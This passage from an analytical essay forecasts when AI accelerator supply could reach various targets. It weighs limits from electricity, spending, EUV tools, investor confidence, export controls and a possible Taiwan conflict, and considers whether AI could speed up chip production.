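The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for a different reason. In essays published in 2025, he argued that much of AI's recent progress came from letting models work longer on each answer and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Reinforcement learning was at first a small part of the cost of training, so developers could expand it cheaply. It is now a large part, so each further improvement costs far more. If he is right, developers might buy more accelerators to keep progress going, or investors might decide the improvements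 aren't worth the price.

### When demand could fall behind

On current trends, the world would have enough hardware for simple uses before the decade ends. Giving everyone one always-on agent would take about 420 million H100e, assuming a model that needs little compute, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The world would have that many in 2029. If half the hardware went to training and research, as at OpenAI, the other half would be enough for everyone's agent around the start of 2030.

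Supply would therefore remain the limit after 2030 only if many people ran several agents, chose larger models or watched generated video, or if companies ran large numbers of agents not tied to individual users. Software companies already use AI in some of these ways, but most other users do not. Demand could also fall short of supply earlier, since many people couldn't afford even the $320 a year that one agent costs.

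### Earliest dates for each target

Suppose demand holds up, accelerators last five years, and AI investment rises from a little over $1 trillion in 2026 to 3% of world output, or $3.6 trillion, in 2029, then stays there. Britain spent more than twice that share of its output on railways at the 1840s peak.

The money would then pay for a billion H100e by 2030, whether computing per dollar improved 20% or 37% a year. The electricity to run them could take longer. AI would have enough in 2030 or 2031 if Patel is right about how much data-centre capacity will open, or in 2032 if the IEA's lower forecast is right and efficiency keeps improving 1.4-fold a year.

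Reaching one H100e per person depends more on prices. With spending of $3.6 trillion a year, the world would reach that level in 2035 if computing per dollar improved 37% a year, or in 2040 if it improved 20% a year. By 2035, those H100e might need only about 500 gigawatts, because most would be in chips far more efficient than Rubin.

Packages, by contrast, haven't become cheaper. The investment Patel forecasts would pay for about 74 million Rubins by the end of 2029. Including older packages still in service, the total would be close to 100 million. Maintaining a billion Rubins would cost 22% of today's world output every year. The world economy would have to triple to bring that down to 7%, the railway peak, which would take until the 2060s at 3% annual growth. A billion packages the size and price of an H100 would cost only about 5% of output a year, so they could be affordable by 2040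 if electricity supply grew fast enough.

| Target | What sets the date | Earliest plausible date |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million H100e | Memory and 3 nm wafers | 2027 |
| 1 billion H100e | Electricity | 2030–2032 |
| 8.3 billion H100e (one per person) | Money | 2035–2040 |
| 100 million packages | Money, with chip factories close behind | 2030 |
| 1 billion packages | Money, then electricity | About 2040 if H100-sized, 2060s if Rubin-sized |
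| 8.3 billion packages (one per person) | Money, then electricity | None on present trends |

The next table leaves out all these limits and shows how the dates depend on growth alone. It starts from roughly 15 million packages and 30 million H100e made in 2026, and each accelerator again stays in use for five years.

| Target | Output grows 1.3-fold a year | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
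| 100 million packages | 2029 | 2029 | 2028 |
| 1 billion packages | 2038 | 2034 | 2031 |
| 8.3 billion packages | 2046 | 2038 | 2033 |
| 100 million H100e | 2028 | 2028 | 2027 |
| 1 billion H100e | 2035 | 2032 | 2030 |
| 8.3 billion H100e | 2044 | 2037 | 2032 |

Package sales grew about 1.3-fold in 2025. If they instead grew at their long-run rate of 1.6-fold a year, factories would be making about 640 million packages a year by 2034. That is ten times as many as all the EUV tools expected in 2030 could make if each package were the size of Rubin and the tools ran at the speed Patel gives.

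A shortage of EUV tools would slow growth in H100e rather than stop it. The number of tools will grow about 25% a year until 2028, and computing per large die has been growing 1.46-fold a year. If both rates continued, H100e output could grow about 1.8-fold a year even if AI's share of the tools stayed the same. The world would then reach a billion H100e in 2031 and one per person in 2035.

### If investors lose confidence

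Investors in AI companies became nervous in October 2026. Meta's shares fell after it raised its spending forecast and announced plans to sell new stock to help fund the spending, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record. Oracle said its capital spending would peak this fiscal year and next, according to CNA's *Microsoft beats quarterly cloud revenue estimates* (2026). Oracle also promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030.

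Some lenders were still willing to lend. In the same month, Elon Musk said SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres, Asianet Newsable reported. Microsoft is also less exposed than its competitors because it still earns more cash than it invests.

A slump could still delay growth by several years. American telecoms companies roughly halved their investment in the three years after 2000, even though internet traffic kept growing. If accelerator output halved in 2027, took until 2030 to recover and then grew 2.5-fold a year again, the world would reach a billion H100e in 2034 instead of 2030.

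### Governments and local opposition

Local opposition has already stopped some data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Aschenbrenner blamed environmental reviews, permits and companies' climate commitments for making power projects take a decade instead of a few years. While chips are scarce, a blocked project mostly changes where accelerators go, because another site can usually take them. Opposition would reduce the world total if it spread to most places with spare electricity.

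Governments can also restrict the models that run on the chips. In June 2026, Big Technology reported that the US government had shut down Fable, one of Anthropic's models. Such an order needn't reduce demand for accelerators, since owners can run other models on the chips. A legal limit on the total computing a company may use would reduce demand directly.

Export controls have a similar effect to blocked projects. As long as ASML and TSMC sell everything they can make, keeping their products out of China changes who gets them but not how many are made. If demand weakened, the lost Chinese customers would matter more. Patel believes Huawei would probably be TSMC's largest customer by now if the United States hadn't cut it off. The controls also give China a reason to develop its own EUV tools, which could raise world capacity in the 2030s.

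### A conflict over Taiwan

A war or blockade that stopped Taiwan's factories would do more damage than any other single event considered here. Patel estimates that Intel and Samsung could then supply only 10 to 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year, instead of hundreds by the end of the decade. This would be 3 to 6 million Rubin packages a year, enough to maintain a stock of only 15 to 30 million. Existing accelerators would keep working, but owners couldn't replace most of them as they wore out.

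Rebuilding elsewhere would take years, even if TSMC's engineers escaped. Chipmaking tools contain chips made in Taiwan, so a chip shortage would delay the machines needed to make more chips. TSMC plans to start making 3 nm chips in Arizona and 2 nm chips in Japan in 2027, but most of its advanced capacity will remain in Taiwan for the rest of the decade. Nobody can give a reliable probability for such a conflict, so the dates above assume that it doesn't happen.

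### If AI companies slow down on purpose

Growing fears about AI's dangers led to calls in autumn 2026 for American AI companies to slow their development of new models. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quotes the analyst Zavier Wong, who warned that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending for this reason or because borrowing became expensive.

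The effect would depend on what the companies slowed. If they only delayed training, they could use the spare accelerators to serve customers who are now waiting. At OpenAI, delaying training could free up to half of the hardware. Orders for new chips might then fall for a while. A long delay would matter more, because better models have brought in much of the new demand. An agreement to limit hardware would hold back growth even if customers wanted more, but it would have to cover competitors in several countries.

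### Could AI speed up its own supply chain?

AI may eventually loosen some of these limits. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes between AI that improves its own software, AI that designs better chips and AI that helps make more of them. Better software raises effective compute without adding any accelerators. Better chip designs add H100e, but only new factories and machines can supply billions of packages.

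The case for a large effect by 2035 is strongest for design. Engineers do most design work on computers and can test many ideas in simulation. Much of Blackwell's advantage over the H100 in inference came from design and networking. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had simplified a circuit for a future TPU. It also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Those gains were small, but the system used early models.

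Suppose AI helped designers so much that, from 2031, computing per die grew 1.8-fold a year instead of 1.46-fold. With 25% more tools each year, output would grow 2.25-fold a year instead of 1.8-fold. The world would reach one H100e per person in 2034, only about a year earlier than at the slower rate. The gain would be small by then because the faster growth would have compounded for only four years, but it would be much larger by 2040.

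Factories are harder to speed up. Building one takes two or three years, and each wafer then takes about three months to process. AI could find defects sooner, keep tools running longer and help ASML and Zeiss train new staff. But some of the time goes into polishing mirrors, pouring concrete and testing machines, which planning alone can't shorten much. At Patel's tool speed, ASML would have to deliver about 310 EUV tools a year from 2031 to have enough by 2035 to maintain a billion Rubins, and it now plans for 110 in 2028. Doubling the average tool's speed would bring the number needed much closer to that plan, so improving the tools may help more than building extra ones.

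AI could also raise the limit on spending by making the world richer. If it raised economic growth from 3% to 6% a year from 2027, world output in 2035 would be about 30% larger than otherwise. The same share of output would then pay for about 30% more accelerators, which is far less than the increase needed to buy a billion Rubins.

Robots could build factories and power stations faster if they became capable enough. But they would need advanced chips on board, because a robot has limited power and must react quickly. Patel expects a smaller chip in each robot to control its movements while data centres do most of the planning, since one accelerator can serve many robots at once. Until chip production grew, millions of robots would compete with data centres for the same wafers.
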